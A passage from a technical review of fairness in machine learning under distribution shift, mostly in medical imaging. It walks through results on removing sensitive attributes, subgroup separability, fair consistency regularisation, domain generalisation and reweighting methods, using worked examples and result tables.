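Chen and colleagues say that their limits for single shifts cannot be combined to cover a compound shift, such as a move between hospitals that changes both disease rates and inputs, without information about intermediate populations. If the change in disease rates is treated as the first step, the limit for the change in inputs depends on how the classifier behaves in an imaginary population, found at neither hospital, where only the disease rates have changed.

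A hospital might instead hope to measure the shift from its own unlabelled data. Asiaee and Aryan show that this is possible if only disease rates have changed. The true- and false-positive rates from the training hospital then still apply, and a group's disease rate follows from the share that the test flags:

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with good images, the test flags 55% of group 2, so the disease rate is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 50%, which is correct. With poorer images, it flags 52.5%, and the same formula gives 46%, so the hospital would slightly underestimate the rate. It would also assume that the test still detects 90% of the sick people in group 2, when it detects 75%.

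## When does removing the sensitive attribute help, and when does it do harm?

Removing the sensitive attribute from a model's representation can help if the attribute was misleading in the training data but is not at the new site. If the link between group and disease is the same at both sites, removal discards information the model could have used. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, gave a proof along these lines and tested it by adding known biases to medical images. In these tests, removal raised accuracy only when the disease looked different in the two groups and the groups were easy to tell apart.

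### Three sources of bias

Jones and colleagues distinguish the disease that a patient really has, D, from the recorded label Y, which may be wrong. They also divide an image into disease features X_D, such as the shape of a skin lesion, and group features X_A, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if the group features add nothing to the disease features when a model predicts the label:

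P(Y | X_D, X_A) = P(Y | X_D)

Three kinds of difference between groups can break this condition:

- **Presentation**: the same disease looks different, so P(X_D | D, A) depends on A. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give the example of clinics in one area that refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics elsewhere, so that their scans show more advanced disease.
- **Prevalence**: the disease is more common in one group, so P(D | A) depends on A. If people of one race have less access to dermatologists, the disease rate among those who do reach a clinic may be unusual.
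- **Annotation**: the same disease receives different labels, so P(Y | D, A) depends on A. Jones and Glocker imagine a language model that labels images from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes in some languages than in others.

These are differences between groups within one dataset, and moving to a new site can create, remove or reverse them. In all three cases, an ordinary model can improve its accuracy on the training data by using the group features.

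### The futility result

Jones and colleagues set two requirements for removal. It is effective if it takes out information about the group that an ordinary model would have encoded. With I for mutual information and Z for the representation, this means that in the training data

I(A; Z_ordinary) > I(A; Z_fair) = 0

Removal is harmless if the representation keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label, so that in the test data

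I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X_D, X_A)

The proof has three steps:

1. If the training data are unbiased, the group features don't help to predict the label, and a well-trained ordinary model ignores them. There is nothing to remove. So removal can be effective only if the training data are biased.
2. If the test data are biased, the group features contain information about the label that the disease features lack. A representation that hides the group cannot use it. So removal can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
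3. When the training and test data come from the same distribution, they are either both biased or both unbiased. Removal therefore cannot be both effective and harmless.

This helps explain why MEDFAIR and other benchmarks found no consistent gain from adversarial methods on held-out data. The result concerns accuracy, so a developer aiming for demographic parity may still accept the loss.

Step 1 assumes that an ordinary model encodes only what helps it predict the label. Jones and colleagues concede that a model with too little training data might also encode irrelevant group features, in which case removal could help even on data from the same source. They doubt this matters much for large networks with plenty of data. But some medical datasets are small, and Parikh and colleagues found that ordinary models encode demographic attributes more strongly than accurate prediction requires.

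Step 2 has a gap, because a representation can use group features and still hide the group. Suppose that malignant lesions are darker than the surrounding skin by a fixed amount, harmless ones match it, and malignancy is equally common in every skin type. Subtracting the skin colour from the lesion colour then gives a perfect diagnosis that contains no information about skin type. An ordinary network might encode the two colours separately, so removal could hide skin type without reducing accuracy, even on data from the same source. The practical conclusion still holds, though. On data from the same source, removal cannot beat the best possible ordinary model, which can do the same subtraction.

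### Two groups with different disease rates

In an invented example, the hospital that supplies the training data has two patient groups of equal size. The disease affects 10% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. In both groups, a sign on the X-ray appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones.

Of every 1,000 patients in group 1, 80 sick patients and 180 healthy patients have the sign, so a group 1 patient with the sign has only a 31% chance of being sick. A model that can use the group and is optimized for accuracy will predict "healthy" for everyone in group 1. In group 2, where the sign means an 80% chance of disease, the same model will predict "sick" for patients with the sign and "healthy" for the rest. A model that cannot use the group will apply the group 2 rule to everyone.

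Now suppose that both models move to a hospital where half of each group is sick:

| Accuracy (%) | Model that uses the group | Model that uses only the sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training hospital, group 1 | 90 | 80 |
| Training hospital, group 2 | 80 | 80 |
| New hospital, group 1 | 50 | 80 |
| New hospital, group 2 | 80 | 80 |

At the training hospital, removing the group costs 10 points of accuracy in group 1. At the new hospital it saves 30.

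Despite the 90% figure, the model that uses the group misses every sick patient in group 1, because its decision threshold treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed illness counts as three times as bad as a false alarm, the model will flag patients in group 1 who have the sign, and the two models will make identical predictions at both hospitals. So the benefit of removing the group depends on the decision threshold as well as on the data.

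Removing the attribute still leaves the predicted risks wrong. Trained on both groups together, the model that uses only the sign assigns a 63% risk of disease to every patient with the sign. At the training hospital, the true risk for these patients is 31% in one group and 80% in the other. At the new hospital it is 80% in both groups, so the model understates the risk equally for both.

### Hiding the group can hide the disease

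The model that uses only the sign satisfies equalized odds, but training against an adversary that guesses the group would still penalize it. The sign is present in 26% of group 1 (8% sick and 18% healthy) and 50% of group 2. An adversary that sees only the sign can guess "group 2" when it is present and "group 1" when it is absent, and be right 62% of the time.

If the sign is the encoder's only input, the only way to make the representation fully independent of the group is to discard the sign, which removes all the model's information about the disease. If the representation only has to be independent of the group given the label, it can keep the sign, because the sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy patients in both groups.

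An encoder that can also see the group can instead treat the groups differently. In this example, the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity flags everyone in group 1 who has the sign but only about half of those in group 2 who do, so it flags 26% of each group. Its accuracy is 80% in group 1 and 66% in group 2. The adversary can learn nothing about the group from these predictions, even though they depend on it, and the classifier misses some sick people in group 2 because of their group.

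The limit on accuracy under demographic parity comes from Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. In this example the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 40 points, and those of the classifier just described add up to 54, because the sign is imperfect. Zhao and Gordon also proved a version for classifiers that only approach parity:

error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ difference in disease rates − demographic-parity gap

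The adversarial training experiment used the Adult income data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners. The weight in the table multiplies the adversary's loss.

| Weight | Overall error (%) | Sum of the two groups' errors (points) | Difference between the groups' errors (points) | Demographic-parity gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
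| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Most of the parity gap disappeared while overall error rose by less than one point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. A developer who keeps increasing the weight until the adversary fails completely may therefore give up a lot of accuracy for very little extra fairness.

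Zhao and Gordon also proved that matching the groups' representations brings their error rates closer together if the same decision rule is best for both groups and the labels contain little noise. In their test, the difference in error rates fell by less than a point and then rose again, although they describe it as gradually decreasing.

### When does invariance make a model robust?

The example suggests that a model should match the sick with the sick and the healthy with the healthy. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed that this depends on the direction of cause and effect. They started from counterfactually fair predictors, whose output is invariant to a change of group, and worked out which independence condition such a predictor must satisfy:

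| How the data arise | Condition on the prediction |
| --- | --- |
| The label causes the input, as in diagnosis from an image | Independent of A given Y (equalized odds) |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links A and Y | Independent of A (demographic parity) |
| The input causes the label, and the way people enter the data links A and Y | Independent of A given Y, if the link is purely spurious |

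The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can pass the relevant test and still depend on the attribute.

Suppose that, in a diagnosis task, the causal relationships and the overall disease rate stay the same at a new site, and only the non-causal link between group and disease changes. In theory, among all predictors that are invariant to group, the one with the lowest loss at the training site is then guaranteed to have the lowest loss at the new site too. A predictor that isn't invariant may do even better, because an invariant predictor must ignore any feature that the group affects, even one that would help with diagnosis at every hospital.

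Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on product reviews, treating the review's sentiment as the sensitive attribute. In one task the model predicted whether the product carried a "Clothing" tag, so the label was a cause of the text. Matching representations within each label made the model more accurate when the link between sentiment and label changed. Matching them overall made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, which the penalty was meant to reduce. In another task the model predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, so the text was a cause of the label, and overall matching worked best. Without any penalty, the model in this second task did worse than chance once the link between sentiment and label had reversed strongly enough.

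Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, applied the same reasoning to chest X-rays. Their main result has a short proof. Let R_ay be a model's average loss for patients of group a with label y. Its total loss at any site is

Σ_y P(y) · [P(A = 0 | y) · R_0y + P(A = 1 | y) · R_1y]

If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups given the label, R_0y equals R_1y, and the total loss doesn't depend on the mix of groups among the sick or among the healthy. A model that satisfies this strict form of equalized odds at the training hospital therefore keeps the same loss at any site where only that mix changes. They also showed that the best model with this stability satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity at any site where disease rates differ between groups.

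For their experiment, Makar and D'Amour selected Stanford patients with pneumonia or with no findings, and left out many of the healthy women. In the resulting training data, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. That works out to a pneumonia rate of about 79% in women and 5% in men. They then tested four models on sets in which this link was weaker, reversed or slightly stronger:

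- The ordinary model was the most accurate on data like the training data, but its AUROC fell quickly as the link weakened.
- A model that matched men and women overall learned to depend on sex in the opposite direction, much like the parity classifier that ignored the sign in half of group 2.
- A model that matched them within each label still relied on sex to some extent.
- A model that first reweighted the patients, so that pneumonia was equally common in both sexes, and then matched men and women overall did best on the test sets least like the training data. It was less accurate than the ordinary model on data like the training data.

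Reweighting solves the problem in the two-group example. It makes the disease equally common in both groups, so the sign is equally common too, and overall matching no longer erases it.

In theory, matching within each label should have worked as well, and Makar and D'Amour attribute its failure to small samples. Training used batches of 64 images. At the stated rates, a typical batch held about 17 women with pneumonia and only two men with it, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Reweighting has a similar weakness. Each man with pneumonia counts 6.6 times, so a few unusual images can have a large effect.

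The theory also requires the disease to look much the same in both groups. Makar and D'Amour point out that heart traces don't meet this requirement, since the same heart condition looks very different in a child and an adult. All their test patients came from Stanford, so the experiment changed the link between sex and pneumonia but not the hospital.

### Subgroup separability

A model can exploit a link between group and disease only if it can tell the groups apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured how easy this is by training networks to predict the sensitive attribute from the image. The table gives the AUROC of these networks for eleven pairs of dataset and sensitive attribute.

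| Collection | Images | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAPILA | Back of the eye | 0.642 | 0.812 | |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 0.723 | 0.803 | |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin conditions | | | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Separability matters because a model's prediction is a weighted average of what is true for each group:

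P(Y | X) = Σ_a P(Y | X, A = a) · P(A = a | X)

If the image reveals the group, one of the weights is close to 1, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, the model applies the same blend of rules to everyone.

Suppose that patients with a certain pattern on an image have a 60% chance of disease in each of two equally sized groups, but doctors have wrongly recorded a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. In that group's records, only 45% of patients with the pattern are listed as having the disease. If a model with a threshold of 50% can easily distinguish the groups, it learns to classify these patients as healthy but still detects disease in the other group. If it can't distinguish the groups at all, it learns the average of 45% and 60%, which is 52.5%, and flags patients with the pattern in both groups,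 because the correct labels in one group compensate for the wrong labels in the other.

Jones and colleagues tested this by mislabelling 25% of the sick patients in one group of each training set. For the five pairs with an AUROC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. As separability rose, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

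Such a bias therefore affects ordinary training least when the groups are hard to tell apart, so removing the sensitive attribute corrects little. The problem may also go unnoticed. If the mislabelling lowers the blended prediction below the threshold, the model misses sick patients equally in both groups, and the fairness gap stays at zero.

### Removal under known biases

The 2025 study by Jones and colleagues used the same eleven pairs to find out when removal beats ordinary training. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set. Each version changed half of the sick patients in one group (women, non-white patients, people aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin):

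- For a difference in presentation, they made the images less sharp.
- For a difference in prevalence, they deleted the patients.
- For a difference in annotation, they labelled the patients as healthy.

They trained models with three methods on every version and on the original data: ordinary training, LNL, and CFair (Zhao and colleagues' method, which matches groups within each label). With five random seeds per combination, this came to 11 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 660 runs. They never altered the test images.

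When the training data were unaltered too, LNL was no more accurate than ordinary training for either group in any of the eleven pairs, as the futility result predicts. The losses were largest where separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that when information about the group is hard to extract, it may be mixed with information about the disease, so that removing the group information damages the disease information.

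On the biased training sets, LNL beat ordinary training only when the groups differed in presentation and separability was high. The gains were a few percentage points at most, mainly for the group with the blurred images. Under the other two biases, LNL helped little or not at all, and in the worst cases it scored more than 20 points below ordinary training.

The experiment's design may explain why blurring was the exception. Every blurred image in the training set showed a sick patient from the altered group, so blur was a reliable clue to both disease and group. Training an encoder to hide the group therefore encourages it to ignore blur, as it needs to do on the sharp test images. The setup resembles the coloured digits on which LNL first succeeded. A real difference in presentation, such as later diagnosis in one group, changes the signs of disease themselves and may be much harder to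 remove cleanly.

Jones and colleagues then averaged the results over the three biases and compared them with separability using Kendall's τ. This statistic is the share of all pairs of results that are in the expected order minus the share in the opposite order.

| Method | τ, unaltered group | τ, altered group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LNL | 0.600 (P = 0.0099) | 0.564 (P = 0.0165) |
| CFair | 0.673 (P = 0.0031) | 0.600 (P = 0.0099) |

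Eleven results give 55 pairwise comparisons, so a τ of 0.600 means that the more separable groups did better under removal, as expected, in 44 comparisons and worse in 11.

The association is clear, but separability may not be the cause. The six most separable pairs are all chest X-rays from two very large collections, and the other five are skin and eye images from smaller collections. Removal might do less harm on chest X-rays because there are more of them, or because their signs of disease are easier to separate from other features. The six X-ray results also share images, so the P values, which treat the eleven pairs as independent, are probably too small.

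CFair's losses are surprising, because matching within each label should preserve the signs of disease when only prevalence differs. Small samples may be part of the reason, as in Makar and D'Amour's experiment. The choice of measure may also contribute, because CFair minimises the balanced error rate, and a model trained that way can lose plain accuracy while detecting more sick patients.

The settings may also have made both methods look worse than necessary. Jones and colleagues gave each method a single adversarial weight for all the datasets, and rejected any setting that let the adversary do better than guessing from the size of the groups, which favours thorough removal. In Zhao and Gordon's test, the last step towards thorough removal did by far the most harm, so a lower weight chosen for each dataset might have done less.

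The results for prevalence seem to conflict with those of Makar and D'Amour, who found that a model with less dependence on sex did better when the link between sex and pneumonia changed. The size of the bias could explain the difference. Deleting half of the sick patients in one group is mild compared with pneumonia rates of 79% and 5%, so a shift would hurt an ordinarily trained model much less.

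Jones and colleagues acknowledge that injected biases are unlikely to capture the complexity of real ones, and that the original collections probably contain biases too. If doctors had underdiagnosed women in the original data, for instance, a model that did the same would score well on the "unbiased" test set. This problem is hard to avoid, because anyone who had a truly unbiased dataset could simply train on it. The training and test images also came from the same collections, so these runs don't show how well removal would work at another hospital.

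### Differences that are medically real

All of these experiments treat the link between group and disease as an error to correct. *No Fair Lunch* argues that some of these links are real. Age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and a model that predicts the disease from brain scans should use signs of age, as a doctor would. Removing them would make its predictions worse at the training hospital and at any other hospital where older people are at higher risk. It may even be right to give the model the patient's age as an extra input when a scan doesn't show it clearly.

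Groups can also have real differences in how a disease presents. Breast cancer, for example, looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. Jones and colleagues add that such differences may make a disease harder to detect in one group, so a performance gap alone does not show a fault in the model.

The right way to handle a link between a sensitive attribute and another variable depends on whether the link is real. The data cannot settle this, just as they cannot settle which causal model to use for counterfactual fairness. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining a setting without bias and asking whether the link would still exist. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would, but the link between race and access to a dermatologist would not.

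Even a real link between group and disease can differ in strength between sites, so a developer preparing a model for a particular hospital needs to know whether the link is strong enough there. In the two-group example, the model that uses the group predicts "healthy" for everyone in group 1, so its accuracy in that group is 100% minus the disease rate. The model that uses only the sign is right 80% of the time whatever the rate. Using the group therefore gives higher accuracy as long as fewer than 20% of group 1 are sick at the new hospital, even if the rate has risen from the original 10%.

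## Can training be changed so that fairness carries over to new sites?

Several training methods have narrowed fairness gaps on data from a new source. But in most of these tests, either training had already used some data from that source, or the data were census records or photographs of faces rather than medical records.

The methods differ in how much they need to know about the new site. Some use unlabelled data from it. Others use labelled data from several other hospitals and try to learn what those hospitals have in common. A developer with data from only one hospital can prepare the model for many imagined shifts, or add artificial images. (Choosing inputs from a causal graph and training on counterfactuals across changing domains have the same aim, but both rely on a causal model that the data cannot confirm.)

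### Unlabelled data from the new hospital

A hospital often has thousands of scans, along with each patient's age and sex, before anyone has labelled the scans for research. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (2019) uses such data by adding a second kind of adversary. One adversary is trained to tell the groups apart, as in LAFTR, and the other is trained to tell the two sites apart within a group.

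The second adversary is there because a fairness gap can grow only if moving to the new site changes at least one group's error rate. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues puts a limit on each change that depends partly on how different the two sites look for that group. Making the sites look alike for both groups should therefore keep the gap close to its old value.

It is hard to know which patients to match, though, because equal opportunity concerns only the sick, and the new hospital's data do not show who is sick. An, Ding and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* and propose a method that does not match the two sites directly.

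Their analysis starts with a feature unrelated to the label, such as the type of scanner. Suppose a model has no equalized-odds gap on images from an old scanner and a gap of 12 points on images from a new one. At a hospital that uses the old scanner for 90% of patients in every group, the overall gap is 1.2 points. At one that uses it for 10%, the gap is 10.8 points. If the training hospital has both scanners, the developer can find the problem and require fairness on each scanner separately. If it has only the old one, the developer can't detect the problem from its data.

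A model that is fair on each scanner can still be unfair overall if it does worse on one scanner and one group is scanned on it more often. A gap in detection can also open if the groups have different mixes of mild and severe cases.

An and colleagues tested the main distinction on computer-generated pictures of objects. Shape was the label, colour was the sensitive attribute, and size was the feature that changed. A LAFTR model trained on mostly small objects and some large ones stayed accurate and fair when most objects were large. A LAFTR model trained only on small objects had poor accuracy and fairness on large ones.

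### Fair consistency regularisation

For the harder case, An and colleagues use distorted images to imitate the differences between sites. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model predicts a label for every image from either source, and the program keeps only the confident predictions.
2. The program distorts each image, for example by cropping it, and penalises the model if its prediction for the distorted image differs from the label it gave the original.
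3. It averages this penalty separately for each combination of sensitive attribute and predicted label, and gives more weight to combinations with few confident predictions. A combination with 100 of them gets four times the weight of one with 400.
4. It adds the ordinary label error and LAFTR's adversarial penalty, and updates the model.

Step 3 is the new part. Without it, the model could become reliable under distortion for one group and stay unreliable for another.

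The theory treats the model that supplies the labels as a teacher. If the teacher is wrong on less than a third of the images in every combination of group and label, the trained model satisfies

equalized-odds gap ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (γ + μ + c·R)

Here γ is the largest difference in the teacher's error rate between combinations, μ is how often the new model may disagree with the teacher, and R is the largest share of any combination for which distortion changes the prediction. The number c describes how well the distortions connect similar images. Two images are neighbours if distortion can make them almost identical. Any small set of images in a combination must have a neighbourhood at least c times its size, and c must be above 3. With c = 5, γ = 4%, μ = 6% and R = 1%, the gap is at most 7.5 points on the two sources' data combined. A developer cannot calculate this limit in practice, because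 γ depends on the teacher's errors at the new site.

An and colleagues tested the method on two collections of face photographs, UTKFace and FairFace. The task was to classify gender, with race as the sensitive attribute. They had labels for UTKFace but only images and race for FairFace. The gap in the table is the average of the racial gaps in the true-positive and true-negative rates.

| Method | Accuracy, UTKFace (%) | Gap, UTKFace (points) | Accuracy, FairFace (%) | Gap, FairFace (points) |
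| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 92.85 | 4.81 | 74.49 | 9.90 |
| LAFTR | 93.24 | 2.44 | 74.35 | 9.79 |
| CFair | 92.51 | 4.75 | 73.53 | 7.26 |
| CFair with DANN | 90.89 | 4.43 | 74.62 | 5.26 |
| LAFTR with ordinary self-training | 96.62 | 2.23 | 83.87 | 9.32 |
| LAFTR with fair consistency | 96.08 | 2.59 | 85.52 | 5.70 |
| CFair with fair consistency | 95.65 | 3.85 | 84.48 | 5.43 |

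LAFTR halved the gap on UTKFace but lost almost all of that advantage on FairFace, much as it did on later census data. With fair consistency, the FairFace gap was 42% smaller than under ordinary training, and accuracy was 11 points higher. Most of the accuracy gain came from self-training, but self-training alone left the gap at 9.32 points, so the improvement in fairness came from the weighting in step 3. CFair with DANN had the smallest gap, but it was about 10 points less accurate than the new method, and its gap varied by about 2 points between runs.

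FairFace images were part of the training data, so FairFace was not an unseen source. The images seem to have mattered less for equalized odds than one might expect. When An and colleagues left them out of the consistency penalty, accuracy fell to 82.43%, but the equalized odds gap was still only 5.85 points. The variance in accuracy across the four combinations of race and gender, a broader measure, rose from 2.82 to 6.80. Equalized odds compares races within each gender, so it does not capture whether a model does worse on one gender in every race.

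The method also depends on the choice of distortions, which An and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. With only cropping and flipping, the LAFTR version reached just 77.32% accuracy on FairFace, although its gap was small (4.27 points). For medical images, a developer would need distortions that resemble a new scanner's effects but leave the signs of disease intact. An and colleagues also moved an income model from California to the other US states. Their method made the model fairer than LAFTR did in most states, with slightly better accuracy.

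### Several training sites and an unseen one

Domain generalisation uses labelled data from several hospitals to train a model that aims to behave the same way at all of them, in the hope that it will also do so at a new one. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) describes a proof that the equalized-odds gap at a new site has an upper limit, which depends on the Jensen–Shannon distance between the training data and the new data. This distance is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they do not overlap. A developer can measure the distances between the training hospitals, but not the distance to a hospital that has supplied no data.

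FATDM, a method of this kind, trains an encoder so that people with the same group and label have similar representations at every training site. FEDORA, the method in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (2023), also creates artificial sites. A separate network redraws the training examples in a random style and with a random sensitive attribute, so that the link between group and label varies across these sites. Training then penalises the classifier for unfairness within a site and for inconsistency between sites.

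Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, compared FATDM, FEDORA, An and colleagues' method and three others on 100,000 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of faces. They trained each model on three of these picture types and tested it on the fourth. The task was to tell elderly from non-elderly faces, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

FEDORA had the smallest equalized-odds gap, at 13.2 points. The other five methods had gaps of 14.3 (An and colleagues' method) to 15.4 points, with FATDM at 15.2. Accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 82.3%. The comparison leaves out ordinary training, so it does not show whether any of the methods made the predictions fairer. It is also a poor test of An and colleagues' method, because the benchmark's rules do not allow methods to use the new type of picture during training.

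In a separate test in the same study, ordinary training reached 88.0% accuracy on this task, about 6 points better than the best fairness methods. Even 88% is unimpressive, because about 88% of the faces must belong to one age class. Otherwise, GroupDRO could not have reached 88.2% accuracy in that test with an F1 score of only 3.75 out of 100. A program that called every face non-elderly would therefore be more accurate than all six fairness methods and have no fairness gap.

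*FEED* (2024) compares DDG-FC, a domain-generalisation method with a fairness constraint, against ordinary training, and the results are mixed. In two of the four domains, DDG-FC narrowed the equalized-odds gap, from 3.7 points to 0.7 and from 9.5 to 0.8. In the other two it widened the gap, from 6.4 to 10.5 and from 7.0 to 11.3. Accuracy changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.4.

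A study of skin-cancer images shows how narrow this kind of robustness can be. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) grouped their training images by seven artefacts, such as rulers, hair and ink marks, and used GroupDRO to focus training on the combinations with the highest error. On a test set in which they had reversed the links between artefacts and cancer, AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.68. It reached 0.74 when they also replaced the skin around each lesion with random noise. But on collections from other sources, performance improved only where the images had artefacts similar to those in the training set. Learning to ignore particular artefacts did not help the models with new ones. The study did not measure gaps between patient groups.

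### Treating the hospital as the sensitive attribute

An adversary can also be trained to predict which hospital a patient attended. This gave a small benefit in the COVID-19 study at four English trusts. *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) added the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, which supplied only 2.6% of the training patients. About 75% of its patients had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% at the English trusts.

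Their second debiasing method used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct predictions. They adjusted the rewards to reduce differences between hospitals. The spreads in the table are standard deviations across the five sites.

| Model | AUROC, all sites | True-positive spread | False-positive spread | AUROC, Vietnam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.866 | 0.075 | 0.246 | 0.723 |
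| Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.074 | 0.227 | 0.757 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.858 | 0.056 | 0.204 | 0.781 |
| Ordinary network without respiratory rate | 0.839 | 0.052 | 0.196 | 0.694 |
| Ordinary decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.876 | 0.086 | 0.264 | 0.836 |

Adversarial training lowered AUROC by 0.014 and barely changed the true-positive spread. It also had little effect on false positives. In Vietnam, the ordinary network wrongly flagged 83% of uninfected patients and the adversarial one 77%. The test included only about 92 uninfected patients there, so the difference is about five people. Reinforcement learning did better on both the true-positive and false-positive spreads and reduced accuracy less. Decision trees, which had no debiasing, ranked the Vietnamese patients best.

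Respiratory rate was the most useful input and one of the two that differed most between the countries. Yang, Clifton and colleagues suggest that busy staff in Vietnam may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell. Dropping respiratory rate made the error rates more equal but lowered AUROC at the Vietnamese hospital, so it would be a poor way to help the patients there.

All five hospitals contributed to both training and testing, so the study does not show how the models would perform at a sixth. It also measures fairness between hospitals, and a model could be fair by that measure while treating men and women differently within each hospital.

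### Patients do not choose hospitals at random

Methods that simply hide the hospital can also remove real information about illness, because age, sex and severity influence which hospital a patient attends. To address this, *CIV-DG* (Bai, Su and Nie, 2026) compares hospitals only among patients of the same sex and similar age.

The model predicts disease from the X-ray, age and sex. Its error e for a patient is the true label minus the predicted probability. A second network, the critic, looks for patterns in e that depend on the hospital within each age and sex group, and the model trains to remove them. The target is

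E[e | hospital, age, sex] = E[e | age, sex]

which means that the model should not systematically overestimate or underestimate risk at one hospital compared with another for the same kind of patient.

Bai and colleagues trained on two of the Boston, Stanford and NIH ChestX-ray14 collections and tested on the third, in rotation:

| Method | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap (points) | Demographic-parity gap (points) |
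| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.801 | 12.45 | 13.10 |
| Critic that ignores age and sex | 0.814 | 10.12 | 10.85 |
| Critic with random hospital assignments | 0.825 | 8.95 | 9.20 |
| SWAD | 0.826 | 8.42 | 9.15 |
| CIV-DG | 0.842 | 6.81 | 6.78 |

This kind of test matters most to a hospital. The equalized-odds gap fell by 45%, and AUROC rose by 0.040. However, the test collection was not entirely new, because every model that Bai and colleagues adapted for X-rays used MedCLIP, an existing image encoder trained partly on X-rays from Boston and Stanford.

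The control with random hospital assignments had no real information about hospitals, yet it produced about 60% of the improvement in both AUROC and equalized odds. It also beat the critic that used the real hospitals but ignored age and sex. Bai and colleagues take CIV-DG's lead over this control as evidence for their causal explanation. The lead is evidence that the hospital information helps, but much of the gain over ordinary training must have another cause.

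The method also assumes that, among patients of the same age and sex, the choice of hospital is unrelated to unmeasured causes of illness. Bai and colleagues note that specialist hospitals receive more complex cases. The X-ray collections give another reason to doubt the assumption, because "No Finding" is much rarer at Stanford than among even the oldest patients in Boston, so a different mix of ages is unlikely to explain the difference.

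The evidence for CIV-DG's gain comes from its developers' experiment. The AUROC gain from SWAD, the weight-averaging method, has more support because SWAD also ranked above ordinary training in MEDFAIR. It did not show smaller fairness gaps there, however.

### Training against imagined shifts

A developer with data from only one source can simulate other populations by giving some people more weight than others. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) did this with the COMPAS data on reoffending. One fairness method left a demographic-parity gap of at most 2 points on the original data. After they reweighted the defendants, the gap was at least 20 points, although the overall distribution of each feature looked almost the same.

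The method alternates between two programs. One searches for the weights that make the current classifier look most unfair, and the other adjusts the classifier in response. These steps repeat, and the final classifier picks at random from the classifiers they produced.

Only an almost useless classifier can guarantee demographic parity under every possible set of weights. The weights could fall entirely on one person in each group, so any two people from different groups would need nearly the same chance of a positive prediction. The experiments used a milder test, in which each person's weight could change by only a limited percentage and each group's total weight stayed fixed.

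Mandal and colleagues ran this test on four non-medical datasets of about 2,000 cases each. As they allowed larger changes in the weights, unfairness generally grew more slowly for their classifier than for three existing fairness methods. Accuracy on the original distribution fell by at most 5% to 10%. The reweighted test cases came from the same source as the training data. Reweighting cannot imitate a new scanner because it creates no new kinds of image.

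ROAD, from Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fairness Road*, brings the same idea to adversarial debiasing. The adversary sees only the predictions, and training gives extra weight to people whose group it can guess easily. In the simpler version, a person's weight is

exp(−L/τ) ÷ (average of exp(−L/τ) in the person's group)

where L is the adversary's loss for that person. Suppose that a group has two members, with losses of 0.105 and 0.693. At τ = 0.5 their weights are 1.53 and 0.47, and at τ = 5 they are 1.06 and 0.94. A small τ concentrates the effort on a few people, and at τ = 0 the model ended up giving everyone the same prediction, the useless outcome that also threatens the broad guarantee. The version that usually worked better sets the weights with a small network, so that similar people get similar weights.

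Grari, Laugel and colleagues tested ROAD on a real shift by repeating the test of Wang and colleagues, training on 1994 census data and testing on data from 2014 and 2015. Most methods did about equally well on the 1994 data, with Wang and colleagues' method slightly ahead. On the later data, ROAD had the best combinations of accuracy and equalized odds. Grari, Laugel and colleagues show this only as curves, and they compare ROAD with other fairness methods, not with ordinary training. Each curve shows the best results from many settings, and a developer in 1994 could not have known which settings those would be.

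Enforcing fairness can greatly reduce accuracy even without a shift. On data about law students, ROAD and a standard adversarial model both had 60% accuracy, compared with 72% for a model trained without a fairness constraint.

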